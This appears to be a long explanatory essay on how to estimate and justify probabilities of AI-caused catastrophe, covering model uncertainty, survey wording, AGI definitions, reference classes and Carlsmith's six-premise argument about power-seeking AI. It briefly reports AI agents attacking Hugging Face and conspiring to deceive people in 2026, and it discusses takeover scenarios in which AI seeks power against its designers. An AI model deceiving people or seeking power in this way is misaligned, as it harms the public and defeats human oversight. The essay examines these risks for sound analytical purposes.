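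His benchmark is commercial aviation, which has roughly one serious accident per ten million flights. The comparison is loose, because it concerns the risk people should accept when they go ahead with something, not the risk at which they should start paying attention. His other example is more useful. Before the space shuttle *Challenger* exploded in 1986, killing its crew of seven, engineers at the company that supplied its booster seals had warned that cold weather made a launch too dangerous. NASA's managers said they aimed for a risk of catastrophic failure of 1 in 100,000. Engineers surveyed afterwards by the physicist Richard Feynman put the risk at about 1 in 100.

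### Why doubt about an argument raises a low estimate

Suppose a report concludes that some catastrophe has a one-in-a-billion chance of happening. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that this is only the chance if the report's argument is sound. The people who wrote it may have relied on a wrong theory, left something out of their model or made a slip in the arithmetic. If X means that the catastrophe happens and A that the argument is sound, then

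P(X) = P(X if A) × P(A) + P(X if not A) × P(not A)

In their example, the argument has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being unsound, and the catastrophe has a one-in-a-thousand chance of happening if the argument is unsound. Multiplying these gives one in a million for the second half of the formula, so the overall risk is about a thousand times the report's figure.

Now take a sceptic with an argument that superintelligence has only a 0.01% chance of causing a catastrophe. She is 95% sure that the argument is sound, and would put the risk at 5% if it weren't. Her overall estimate should be

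0.95 × 0.01% + 0.05 × 5% ≈ 0.26%

This is 26 times what her argument gave. Improving the argument's figure would hardly help her, because even if it were zero, the total would still be 0.25%. What matters is how far she trusts the argument and how bad things look without it:

| Trust in the argument | Total if the risk without it is 0.1% | Total if the risk without it is 5% | Total if the risk without it is 50% |
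|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.03% | 1.0% | 10% |
| 95% | 0.015% | 0.26% | 2.5% |
| 99% | 0.011% | 0.06% | 0.5% |

Ord and colleagues concede that the hardest of these numbers to estimate is the risk if the argument is wrong. A sceptic who puts it at 0.1% ends up close to her original estimate. But she needs a separate reason for choosing such a low figure, because she can't use the argument she is supposing to be wrong.

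If she keeps the 5% and wants to get below Chappell's one in a million, the chance that her argument is mistaken must be below 1 in 50,000. Few arguments are that reliable. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the best ones, and a seriously flawed paper can go unretracted. Arguments about a technology that nobody has built are unlikely to be more reliable than those papers.

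Before an American collider called RHIC began operating, physicists calculated that the risk of its producing a kind of matter that would consume the Earth was below two in a billion per year. The calculation took around 30 steps, so even a 1 in 10,000 chance of error at each step would give the whole argument a 0.3% chance of being wrong. Part of the case for safety was that cosmic rays had caused similar collisions for billions of years without destroying the Earth. In 2005, when RHIC had been running for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom noticed a gap in this reasoning, because people can only find themselves on a planet that has survived, however rare such planets are. Their corrected estimate was even lower than the original, below one in a trillion per year, so the flaw had not hidden a danger, although nobody could have known that beforehand.

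The legal article *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) applies the same reasoning to courts that have to judge such experiments. It mentions a physicist who spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰. No matter how good the physics is, the chance of a mistake in the argument is far larger than that.

Doubt can raise or lower an estimate. It raises a figure close to zero, because almost any alternative is higher, and lowers one close to 100%. A figure of 10% barely moves when the chance of error is small.

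A sceptic can also reduce the doubt by finding a second, independent argument. If each argument has a 5% chance of failing, both fail only 0.25% of the time, and the total in the example falls from 0.26% to about 0.02%. But the reasons for scepticism about superintelligence are not independent. If AI turns out to be able to do original research on its own, it could overcome diminishing returns and find whatever current methods lack, so two of the reasons would fail together. Most of them are also reasons to expect delay, and don't put the risk anywhere near 0.01%.

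### Cowen, Alexander and the "safe uncertainty fallacy"

The economist Tyler Cowen thinks uncertainty should make people less preoccupied with extinction. In *Existential risk, AI, and the inevitable turn in human history* (2023), he argued that nobody can foresee the longer-term results of AI, just as nobody at the start of printing foresaw the good or bad it would bring. He recommended "radical agnosticism", which treats every specific scenario, including extinction, as unlikely. He also thought that people become more pessimistic the longer they argue about the future, because destruction is easier to describe than how a complicated society will hold together. Cowen still supported work on making AI safe and had funded some of it.

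The blogger Scott Alexander replied in *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy* (MR is Cowen's blog, *Marginal Revolution*). The fallacy is to reason that because nobody has any idea what will happen, everything will be fine. Alexander imagined astronomers spotting an alien starship a hundred miles long on its way to Earth, where not knowing what to expect would reassure nobody.

Alexander then tried three ways of repairing Cowen's argument and found a problem with each. The first was that new inventions have a low base rate of killing everyone, since none has done so yet. That rate depends on the reference class, the group of past cases used to set a starting probability. Alexander could instead choose hominid species that met a more intelligent successor, for which he put the extinction rate near 100%. The second repair gave extinction a 1% chance because it is only one of a hundred possible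 outcomes, but anyone can write a longer list, and nothing makes the items on it equally likely. The third was to treat the probability of a danger as zero until somebody proves the danger exists. In response, Alexander recalled that early in the COVID-19 pandemic, doctors said there was no evidence that the virus spread between people, when nobody had yet studied the question. He estimated a 33% chance that AI causes human extinction.

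Alexander is right that unpredictability doesn't make extinction unlikely. But his summary is a little unfair to Cowen, who also gave practical reasons for going ahead. Cowen argued that Americans' long period of stability was ending anyway, that AI would bring large benefits and help with other existential risks, and that waiting would let China take the lead. These reasons are also forecasts, and someone who says that nobody can predict the effects of AI cannot also be confident that the good will considerably outweigh the bad. Cowen's remark about pessimism holds up better, as a reason to distrust vivid stories of doom.

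*AI risks* (2023), a blog post, reports that Cowen replied to Alexander, and it offers a different reason for calm. It distinguishes things that harm people by themselves, such as hippos and smallpox, from things that harm people only when misused, such as knives. It notes that computers had become enormously more capable without any yet asking its owner not to switch it off. Unlike an appeal to ignorance, this was evidence, and in 2023 it was a fair reason to lower one's estimate of the risk. It has been much weaker since 2026, when agents attacked Hugging Face and conspired to deceive people.

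In 2026 Cowen was still pressing people who worry about AI, this time to make predictions that investors could act on. Yglesias (2026), in *The economy could survive a downtick in A.I*, answered that the investment advice he had received from them was mostly optimistic, such as buying shares in Nvidia, and had made good money. That success supports their view of how fast AI would advance, but it is weak evidence about extinction, since nobody could collect on a bet that humanity would die out.

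### Is "cannot rule it out" enough?

A commenter on Chappell's essay, "fergusq", rejects the 1% in the first premise. Fergusq argues that superintelligence might arrive in any of a great many decades, so each has a chance far below 1% unless some evidence singles it out. Fergusq sees hardly any such evidence, because current language models cannot work out which abilities they lack and then learn them efficiently. Chappell replied that superintelligence is more likely in a decade that follows surprising progress and in which a fair number of experts think further progress could soon produce it.

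The sceptic answered with the example of Ada Lovelace, who in 1843 warned against exaggerated ideas about Charles Babbage's design for a mechanical computer. Progress looked rapid then too, but no one built a general-purpose digital computer until 1945. Chappell accepted the example as consistent with his view. Lovelace could reasonably have been 99% sure that progress would soon hit an obstacle, and he was defending only the remaining 1%. He also thought no one could credibly deny that the present ranks among the 100 greatest periods of breakthrough in computer science before superintelligence. If each of those periods were equally likely to lead to superintelligence, ours would have a 1% chance.

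Even a much smaller prior doesn't justify ignoring the risk. Spreading the arrival of superintelligence evenly over the next 10,000 years gives each decade a 0.1% chance. If its arrival carries a 10% chance of catastrophe, the risk for this decade is one in ten thousand, a hundred times Chappell's threshold. There is also now reason to give the present decade more than an equal share of the probability. METR's findings at Anthropic, which came after this exchange, are evidence that AI is already speeding up its own development, though they don't show that the abilities fergusq considers missing are within reach.

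Another commenter, Yarrow Bouchard, objected that a 2% chance of superintelligence within a decade is unfalsifiable, because the person who said 2% can still claim to have been right if the decade passes without it. The same is true of a 0.002% forecast, so the objection gives no reason to prefer the lower number. Bouchard also noted that far more scientists and philosophers believe in Hinduism than in near-term AGI, and asked whether Hinduism should therefore get more than 1%. That is a good reply to anyone who bases the 1% only on how many serious people believe in near-term AGI. David Mathers, a third participant, answered that AGI would not violate any known law of physics, and that some of the world's leading AI companies are trying to build it.

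Mathers's answer also shows that Chappell's argument depends on evidence as well as uncertainty. Nobody can rule out that a fair coin will land heads 40 times in a row, yet the chance is about one in a trillion. Likewise, "We can't be confident that it's more than a decade away" doesn't by itself imply a probability of "at least 1%". That number has to come from what people know, such as the recent pace of progress, the money and talent behind the attempt, and the existence of human brains as proof that matter can think. These facts make 1% a reasonable figure. Someone who had never heard of computers would be even more uncertain but would have no reason to choose 1%.

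Ord and colleagues dealt with a similar worry, that their method might seem to forbid everything, even dropping a pencil, since nobody can prove that doing so won't destroy the world. They replied that there is no plausible way for dropping a pencil to cause that disaster, so refusing to drop it seems just as likely to cause it, and the two possibilities cancel out. Superintelligence could plausibly cause a disaster, but it could also plausibly prevent one. In *X-Risk Agnosticism*, Chappell suggests that a safe AI could protect people from other threats far better than today's police can. So uncertainty doesn't settle whether it is more cautious to build superintelligence sooner or later. It gives a stronger reason to investigate, because better information would help with either decision. This reason doesn't rely on multiplying a minuscule probability by vast stakes, since 1% and 0.26% are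 ordinary small probabilities. Whether the money would do more good elsewhere is a separate question.

### How dividing the outcomes changes the numbers

Trying to get a probability from ignorance, as some people do, can produce contradictions. Alexander holds that someone who knows nothing about a statement should give it 50%, as with the nonsense question "are bloxors greeblic?" But if bloxors can be greeblic, plimmish or drobe, and only one at a time, that person would give each of the three statements 50%, for an impossible total of 150%.

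Dividing 100% equally among the possible outcomes avoids this mistake, but then each outcome's probability depends on how the outcomes are listed. Extinction gets 50% if the only outcomes listed are survival and extinction, but a third if survival is split into being better off and being worse off than before.

Other ways of assigning equal probabilities make extinction extremely unlikely. Suppose the number of people alive after superintelligence could be anything from zero to 8 billion, with every number equally likely. Extinction is then one outcome among 8 billion and one. If humanity might spread across many galaxies, the upper limit rises and the chance of extinction falls further. Alternatively, suppose each person has an independent 50% chance of survival. About half of humanity then almost certainly lives, and the chance that everybody dies is far smaller than one in a trillion.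 All these calculations start from the same ignorance, but the chances of extinction they produce differ by many orders of magnitude.

To choose between them, a person needs some idea of what could cause the deaths. The even spread makes "exactly 4,317,209,555 people survive" as likely as "nobody survives". But an AI that took over the world's farmland, or changed the atmosphere to suit its machines, would threaten everybody at once, so zero deserves more weight than a randomly chosen number. This shared threat also makes separate coin tosses a poor model, because one person's death would make the next person's more likely. Some people might survive in remote places, though, so small numbers above zero deserve weight too.

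Chappell's agnosticism partly avoids this problem because he divides his confidence among methods of estimating the risk. These might include reasoning from humanity's record of survival, the apparent absence of aliens, expert opinion or the arguments themselves. Suppose four such methods have equal weight, and one gives 10% while the rest give practically nothing. The average is 2.5%. Adding six more methods that give practically nothing lowers it to 1%, so the number still depends on how finely a person divides the methods. But lowering the average to one in a million would take 100,000 equally weighted methods, with only one giving 10%. The case for paying attention is therefore much less sensitive to how the methods are divided than any particular percentage is.

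### The objection from those who are nearly certain

Yudkowsky and his co-author Nate Soares reject the wide range from the other direction. In *Are you just pessimistic?*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they consider a reader who has heard plausible stories, both hopeful and frightening, and settles on a medium-sized probability of catastrophe. They compare this to a prediction that in 200 years there will be exactly eight whales, all of them purple. An inventive writer could fill a book with stories about how it happened, but the outcome would still be very unlikely, because it is so specific that it won't happen unless somebody powerful is aiming for it.

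They say the same about a superintelligence that leaves people alive and well. They argue that researchers will probably eventually build AI far smarter than any human, that current methods give people very little control over what such an AI aims for, and that most of its possible aims are bad for people. *An artificially structured argument for expecting AGI ruin* breaks a similar argument into explicit premises. One premise is that without breakthroughs in alignment (the work of getting AI to pursue what people want), an AI that can reason about all the hard sciences as well as people do will by strong default not value human survival as an end. Another is that such an AI, if it understood its situation, would want to kill all humans if it could.

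Yudkowsky and Soares are right that counting stories is no way to set a probability. But "most directions aren't good" also depends on how the outcomes are divided, so it has the same weakness. Most arrangements of metal and fuel don't fly, but airliners do because engineers aim for the few that work. AI companies are likewise aiming for AI that treats people well. The argument therefore depends almost entirely on whether current methods give these companies very little control, an empirical claim that readers can accept to different degrees.

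Doubt about one's own argument lowers a very high estimate. Someone who thinks an argument implies a 95% chance of catastrophe, is 70% confident in that argument, and would otherwise estimate 5% should end up at 68%. Yudkowsky and Soares, who want humanity to stop developing superintelligence, say that even a fifty-fifty chance would be far more than enough to justify an aggressive international response. Chappell, who puts the chance at about 1%, would consider 99.9% of the world's resources far too much to devote to preventing such catastrophes, and 0.001% too little.

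## Turning a forecast into questions that can be answered

Richard Chappell gives at least a 1% chance that superintelligence arrives within five years, and Scott Alexander gives a 33% chance that AI causes human extinction. Both could be right, because their estimates are for different events. Other forecasts are harder to compare because they don't specify the event.

The investor Nathan Benaich published his *State of AI Report 2026* in October with nine predictions for the next 12 months. Lee (2026) points out in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* that the last one, "AGI 2027", is the only one without a definition. Benaich takes scoring seriously. He counted two of his previous ten predictions as right, five as partly right and three as wrong, and he holds a prediction with several conditions to all of them. But "AGI 2027" has no conditions, so in a year Benaich could point to an impressive system and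 call the prediction right, while a critic could point to something the system can't do and call it wrong.

### A definition, a date and a test

Defining AGI isn't enough to settle whether it exists. In October 2026 the news site Cybernews asked 103 AI researchers about AGI, which it defined as a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks outside its original training. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026), 22.3% thought AGI already existed, 24.3% expected it within two years and 3.9% thought it impossible. The researchers all had the same definition and could look at the same AI systems, but the definition doesn't specify how wide the range of tasks must be or how reliably the system must perform them.

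The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) uses a stricter definition. The system must be on sale and cost at most five times as much as human labour. It must also outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in each mainly non-physical occupation. The institute asked its standing panel of experts how likely it was that more than half the panel would agree, before 2100, that such a system exists, so even readers who dislike the threshold can see what would count as a yes.

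The median expert gave an 80% chance that AGI would arrive before 2100. The institute also asked when AGI would arrive if it did so before 2100, and the median answer was 2050. An expert who gave both answers, and thought that AGI arriving before 2100 was as likely to come before 2050 as after, would put the chance of AGI by 2050 at 40% (0.8 × 0.5), not 50%.

A question also has to concern one of the three stages that Sarma and colleagues distinguish, so "AGI 2027" could become three questions:

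| Stage | Question | What decides it |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | By the end of 2027, will an AI system beat professionals at the 90th percentile on at least 180 of 200 listed office tasks? | Blind grading by an evaluator that both sides chose in advance |
| Deployment | By the end of 2029, will a quarter of large American companies use AI to do all the work of a job that a person held in 2026? | A yearly government survey of businesses |
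| Social change | By the end of 2032, will fewer than 58% of American adults be working or looking for work? | Official labour statistics |

Someone can answer yes to the capability question and no to the other two without contradiction. Researchers can also ask how society would change if a capability arrived. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026) put questions of this kind to 69 leading economists. In 2025, 62.6% of American adults were working or looking for work. According to InvestmentNews' *Economists expect AI to lift growth, but not transform it*, the economists expected that share to be 59.2% in 2050 if AI progress is slow and 55.0% if it is rapid.

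The stage that matters depends on the decision. A government worried about AI cyberattacks needs to know when AI can first carry them out, which may be well before any system counts as AGI. A government planning unemployment benefits can watch the labour market. Sarma and colleagues report that in policy exercises held in 2024, participants' recommendations varied greatly with how they defined AGI and how much time they thought they had.

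### How wording changes the answer

Sarma and colleagues cite two dates, 69 years apart, from a survey of 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI journals and conferences. Grace, Stewart and colleagues ran the survey in autumn 2023 and reported it in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). They asked 1,714 of the researchers when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. They asked 774 when machines would be able to do every occupation better and more cheaply, which they called full automation of labour. The combined forecast gave a 50% chance of reaching the first milestone by 2047 and the second by 2116.

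Since occupations consist of tasks, the two dates should be close together. Both questions included the instruction "Think feasibility, not adoption." The 69-year gap is therefore poor evidence that AI researchers expect employers to adopt the machines slowly, even though Sarma and colleagues say that full automation requires deployment. It would be better evidence if many of the researchers ignored the instruction, which Grace and colleagues consider possible.

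Grace and colleagues don't know what caused the gap. Only the people asked about tasks were told to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Those asked about occupations first had to consider truck drivers, surgeons, salespeople and AI researchers, and then name a job that machines would take over late. Thinking about particular jobs may have made full automation seem further off. The gap has lasted. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports that researchers in 2016 expected full automation of occupations in 122 years and automation of all tasks in 45. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) gives the corresponding dates from the latest round as 2098 and 2042. AI Impacts conducted that round in December 2024 and published it in September 2026.

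An even smaller change, in the format of the question, doubled the forecast time in the 2023 survey. Some respondents gave a probability for each of several years, and others gave a year for each of several probabilities. The first format put a 50% chance of machines that can do every task 34 years away, and the second put it 17 years away. Grace and colleagues gave the formats equal weight because they didn't know which was more accurate.

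Their questions about catastrophe produced a stranger result. The median respondent gave a 5% chance that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". Other respondents were asked how likely people's inability to control advanced AI was to cause the same outcome, and their median was 10%. Losing control is only one way AI could cause the catastrophe, so it can't be more likely than all the ways combined. Both questions also covered disempowerment, so a headline about a "5% chance of extinction" would misreport the first result.

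"Catastrophe" can mean something much milder. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts assessed 24 kinds of AI risk and judged 18 of them more than 10% likely to cause a catastrophe by 2030. Losses of more than $100 billion were enough to count as a catastrophe, according to IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* (2026), and single hurricanes have cost more than that.

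Researchers also use the same name for different events. Grace and colleagues use "high-level machine intelligence", or HLMI, to mean machines that can do every task. *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) only requires HLMI to do most human professions as well as a typical person. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) requires it to beat the median paid worker at more than 90% of economically relevant tasks. In one passage, Sarma and colleagues mistakenly attach Müller and Bostrom's definition to Grace and colleagues' dates.

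Still, wording doesn't explain every disagreement. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* describes 421 people, recruited mostly online, who forecast HLMI using the same definition as Grace and colleagues' respondents. Half of these 421 forecasters expected HLMI by 2030.

### The 96% forecast about an exam

A question can have a clear test but a misleading title. In December 2016, a user of the forecasting site Metaculus, Anthony (2016), posted *Will there be Human-machine intelligence parity before 2040?* By November 2025, about 2,800 people had made forecasts, and the site showed a 96% chance. Someone who read only the title might conclude that AI was almost certain to equal human intelligence by 2040.

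The criteria describe an exam in which three expert interviewers spend two hours asking the same questions of a machine and three graduate students, one each in physics, mathematics and computer science. The interviewers choose questions that favour the students. Everyone can use the internet but can't consult other people, and an outsider grades the answers without knowing who wrote them. Manifold, a site where people bet with play money, quotes these criteria in a related question, *Human-machine intelligence parity achieved before 2030*.

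This is a demanding exam, and whether a machine has passed it is far easier to settle than whether the machine is AGI. But a machine could pass without being able to manage a building site or learn a new job over several months. One Manifold trader said language models were already about as good as experts at some kinds of exam questions. So 96% was a sensible forecast for the exam, but weak evidence that AI would match people at everything else. Sarma and colleagues see this as a general problem with forecasting sites, which need outcomes that somebody can check. Such outcomes tend to be narrower and easier to achieve, so the predicted dates tend to be earlier.

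If nobody holds the exam, the person who wrote the Manifold question will settle it by estimating whether an existing AI could pass, so traders are betting partly on his opinion. Metaculus annulled another question, about when an AI program would make better forecasts than the site's human users, so predictions on that question will never be judged right or wrong.

### A share of votes reported as a probability

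In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute gave its expert panel descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress up to the end of 2030. It asked what percentage of panellists would, at that date, choose each description as the best match for what had happened. The average answer for "rapid" was 23%. The institute reported this as a 23% chance that the world would most closely match the rapid scenario.

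A share of votes is different from a probability. An election forecaster can expect a candidate to get 55% of the vote and be 90% sure that she will win. Yarrow Bouchard noticed this confusion in a survey of the LEAP panel of AI experts, and the blogger titotal then analysed it in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey of AI experts*.

Take an expert who thinks rapid progress has a 23% chance. She expects 86% of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happens and 20% to choose it if it doesn't, roughly as in one of titotal's examples. The institute's scoring rule rewards the average of these possibilities, so her best answer is

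0.23 × 86% + 0.77 × 20% ≈ 35%

The original report would have presented this as a 35% chance of rapid progress, although she believes the chance is 23%. Most people probably don't do this calculation in the middle of a long survey, and the question with its three scenarios was three and a half pages long. David Mathers, who also joined the debate about Chappell, admitted that he had misread it. He is a superforecaster, someone with a proven record in short-range forecasting tournaments, and if even he misread the question, the 23% is probably a mixture of answers to different questions.

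The institute corrected the report to say that the average expert expects 23% of panellists to choose "rapid". It defended the question as a way to score its experts in 2030, when people may still disagree about how fast AI progressed but anyone can count the panel's votes. It added that its main findings rest on other evidence. titotal accepted both points but considered this a key question, because few of the survey's 18 questions were about AI progress in general. titotal suggested asking experts directly how likely each scenario is, and separately how they expect the panel to vote. Their direct answers would show what they believe, and the institute could still score their predictions about the vote.

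Even in the slow scenario, some homes already have robots that can make coffee and unload a dishwasher. An expert who expected less progress than that still had to choose "slow" as the best match, so a forecast of slow progress may include futures with hardly any progress. Rewording the report couldn't fix this problem with the scenarios.

### Breaking a forecast into steps

Some forecasts involve so many events that a single probability hides where people disagree. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith divided one route to catastrophe into six premises. He estimated the chance of each by 2070, assuming that the earlier ones were true:

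1. It becomes possible and affordable to build highly capable AI that makes plans and understands its own situation (65%).
2. There are strong incentives to build and use it (80%).
3. It is much harder to build AI that won't seek power in unintended ways than AI that will but still looks attractive to use (40%).
4. Some of the AI in use seeks power in this way and does enormous damage (65%).
5. The power-seeking grows until humanity permanently loses power (40%).
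6. This loss is an existential catastrophe (95%).

Multiplying the six probabilities gives about 5%. Carlsmith later raised his estimate to more than 10%. The list helps people find where they disagree. For example, someone who accepts every figure except the third, and would put that one at 80%, gets about 10% instead of 5%.

Multiplication also shows how quickly a chain of likely steps becomes unlikely:

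| Chance of each step | Three steps | Six steps |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 12.5% | 1.6% |
| 80% | 51% | 26% |
| 90% | 73% | 53% |

This is a fair warning to anyone persuaded by a detailed story of doom, since the story is less likely than its least likely step. But the same arithmetic can make almost anything look unlikely. In August 2015, the statistician Nate Silver listed six stages Donald Trump had to get through to win the Republican presidential nomination. He gave Trump a 50% chance at each, or about 2% overall, and Trump won it. Eliezer Yudkowsky later called this kind of mistake the "multiple-stage fallacy".

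One way to make the mistake is to treat linked steps as independent. Suppose there is a 50% chance that AI is hard to control. If it is, each of six steps towards disaster has a 90% chance, and if it isn't, each has a 10% chance. Each step then has a 50% chance overall, and multiplying the six together gives 1.6%. But the true chance of all six is about 27% (half of 0.9⁶, plus a negligible amount for the case where AI is easy to control). Links can also make disaster less likely, for example if the damage in Carlsmith's fourth premise frightens governments into preventing the outcome in the fifth.

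Carlsmith avoids the simplest version of this error because each of his percentages assumes that the earlier premises are true. It is still hard to imagine a world in which four alarming things have already happened and judge how likely the fifth is. When he tried low and high probabilities for his premises, the result ranged from about 1% to about 40%. Nate Soares, Yudkowsky's co-author, went through the same six premises in a review and got a result above 75%.

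The number of steps is also partly a matter of choice. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) rearranges Carlsmith's argument and lists an AI's awareness of its situation as a separate precondition, though Carlsmith had already included something similar in his first premise. Adding it again at 80%, without raising the probability of the first premise, would wrongly cut the total by a fifth. Pessimists can similarly lower the odds of humanity's survival by listing six things that must go right and giving each a 50% chance. Carlsmith checked his estimate by rewording the argument with three premises, and again got about 5%. He didn't think this removed much bias, because he was already used to thinking in terms of the original six.

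An estimate of the total risk is too low if it leaves out other routes to the same outcome. Carlsmith's 5% covers only AI that seeks power against its designers' intentions. It doesn't include people using AI to seize power, or AI with bad aims that causes a catastrophe without seeking power. If these other routes together had an independent 3% chance, the total would be about 8% (1 − 0.95 × 0.97). For the same reason, a critic who refutes one of Carlsmith's premises still has to consider the other routes.

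### A checklist for reading a published forecast

1. What exactly has to happen, in the forecaster's own words and not the headline's?
2. Does the forecast concern what AI can do, how widely people use it, or how society changes?
3. What is the deadline, and does the date assume that the event will happen at all?
4. Who decides whether it has happened, and what if nobody runs the test?
5. Could an AI pass the test without having the ability in the headline?
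6. Is the number a probability, or a share of people expected to give some answer?
7. Has anyone asked the same question in different words, and how much did the answer change?
8. If the forecaster multiplied several steps, does each probability assume the earlier steps, does any step appear twice, and which other routes are missing?

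## Deciding whether a probability can be justified

A forecast can have a clear event, a deadline and a test, and its probability can still be a guess. Two people may agree completely about what would have to happen for AI to kill everyone by 2100, yet one may put the chance at 0.1% and the other at 10%. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that neither number should guide government policy. Their newsletter's index still listed the piece among their foundational essays in 2026.

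### The case against extinction probabilities

If a stranger announced an 80% chance of aliens landing within ten years, most people would ask for evidence. Narayanan and Kapoor think people forget to ask for it when the subject is AI, because most probabilities they see elsewhere come from a sound method. They know of three ways to justify a probability to a sceptic: induction from past cases, deduction from a theory, and the forecaster's own judgement.

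Car insurers use induction, estimating a driver's risk from past accidents among similar drivers. Choosing a different group of drivers might change the estimate by 20%, which is good enough for setting a price. Human extinction has no comparable record. Forecasters have tried using animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people, but Narayanan and Kapoor argue that none of these can be used to predict whether people will build superintelligence or lose control of it.

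Scientists can estimate the chance of an asteroid catastrophe, though nobody has ever seen one, by combining induction with deduction. They have observed thousands of small impacts and can model how the frequency of impacts depends on their energy, so they can estimate how often much larger ones occur. They can then use data from nuclear weapons tests and some physics to estimate how large an impact would throw up enough dust to darken the sky and ruin agriculture worldwide.

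The method works much less well when people are involved. The blogger titotal, in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, tries it on more than 13,000 terrorist attacks over 50 years. The death tolls follow a regular curve, and extending it to the whole human race gives a 3 in a billion chance that a terrorist attack causes extinction in the next 50 years. But titotal advises against taking this estimate seriously. The death tolls in the data differ by a factor of about a thousand, and the extrapolation goes ten million times further. If the curve bent slightly downwards, the answer could be a thousand times lower. A similar curve for deaths caused by AI would have far fewer data points, all from today's systems.

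Some forecasters have tried to apply deduction to AI by assuming that AGI would need about as much computation as the human brain. Narayanan and Kapoor consider this far less reliable than the asteroid model. This approach also doesn't address whether people could control the resulting AGI.

That leaves personal judgement, and people's judgements differ widely. In one tournament, the middle half of AI experts' estimates of the chance of extinction by 2100 ran from 0.25% to 12%. The format of the question can matter even more. In a survey titotal cites, college graduates' median estimate of the chance that AI causes extinction was 2%. In a follow-up, people from the same sample saw examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and then answered in the form "1 in X". Their median was 1 in 30 million, about 600,000 times lower.

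Close agreement on a number wouldn't show that it is well founded either. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports the answers of 241 language models to a survey question about extinction or similarly severe disempowerment. The median was 10%, and the middle 90% of answers fell between 3.5% and 15.8%, while human researchers' answers had ranged from 0% to 100%. The models learned from much of the same text, so they may be repeating a number that people often write. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), a review that takes the danger seriously, acknowledges that there is no standard method for calculating the risk.

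Narayanan and Kapoor object to governments using probability forecasts of one-off events, because a government that restricts people's freedom owes them reasons that don't depend on beliefs reasonable people can reject. They don't object in principle to giving such events a probability, and they think companies may find the forecasts useful. They also accept forecasts of nearer milestones, such as benchmark scores or the effect of AI on jobs. Forecasters can build a record on such questions, and a government preparing for job losses needs less certainty than one that wants to stop AI development. They agreed with Metaculus's 96% forecast about the exam, though they thought the result would mean little for policy.

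### Choosing a reference class

Accurate counts of past cases can support more than one probability. *Resolving the Reference Class Problem At Scale* (Roth and Tolbert, 2025) uses an old example about a rodeo that 1,000 people attend and only 10 pay for. Ten of those attending are scouts, and nine of them paid. Three are Canadians, and two of them paid. Alfred is both a scout and a Canadian. The chance that he didn't pay is 99% if he is treated as a member of the crowd, 10% as a scout and 33% as a Canadian. The usual advice is to pick the most specific group with enough data, but Alfred is the only Canadian scout, so that group has no other cases to count.

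Roth and Tolbert show that this problem shrinks when someone makes many predictions. Suppose one hospital model gives each of a thousand patients a 30% chance of returning within 12 weeks, and another gives the same patients 10%. After 12 weeks, the hospital can count how many returned and show that at least one model was wrong. Nobody can do this for a one-off event such as the arrival of superintelligence. Calling a probability subjective doesn't avoid the problem either. The philosopher Alan Hájek argues in *The reference class problem is your problem too* that it also affects people who treat probabilities as degrees of belief.

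In the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Taboo "Outside View"*, Daniel Kokotajlo reserves "reference class" for a large sample of closely similar cases and calls anything looser an analogy. By that standard, the three main candidates for AI are analogies:

| AI compared with | What happened before | What it suggests about AI | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Past technologies | None has wiped out humanity | Extinction is very unlikely | Earlier technologies couldn't design their own successors |
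| Past economic transformations | Electricity and the industrial revolutions took decades | Change will be slow enough for people to react | AI might speed up its own development |
| More capable species displacing others | The arrival of humans often led to the extinction of large mammals | Extinction is a serious danger once AI far surpasses people | Nobody designed humans to look after mammoths |

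Even the comparison with past technologies doesn't produce a definite number. After n technologies that didn't destroy the world, a simple rule gives the next one a 1/(n + 2) chance of doing so. Counting 98 past technologies gives 1%, and counting 9,998 gives 0.01%, so the result depends on whether computing counts as one technology or thousands. Scott Alexander adds in *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities* that AI is more likely to destroy the world than a new way of cracking walnuts is. That is a reason to start above the average for all technologies, but it doesn't determine how far above.

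Narayanan favours the comparison with economic transformations. In *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn't All That Revolutionary*, a 2026 interview with Persuasion, he still expected AI's effects to take decades. But in a keynote that July, *What will be left for us to work on?* (Narayanan, 2026), he said his framework holds unless there is a discontinuity, such as AI improving itself. Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, describes the opposing camp as expecting such a discontinuity within a few years. Counting past transformations can't settle that dispute. Someone who finds METR's evidence from Anthropic persuasive should give the comparison less weight.

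People's estimates seem to depend heavily on which comparison they start from. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* (2024) describes a group of sceptics who started from the assumption that the world usually changes slowly, and a worried group who started from what humans did to less intelligent species. The sceptics' median estimate of the probability of an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100 was 0.12%, and the worried group's was 20%. Neither figure can be calculated from the comparison behind it, and many less intelligent species still live alongside humans.

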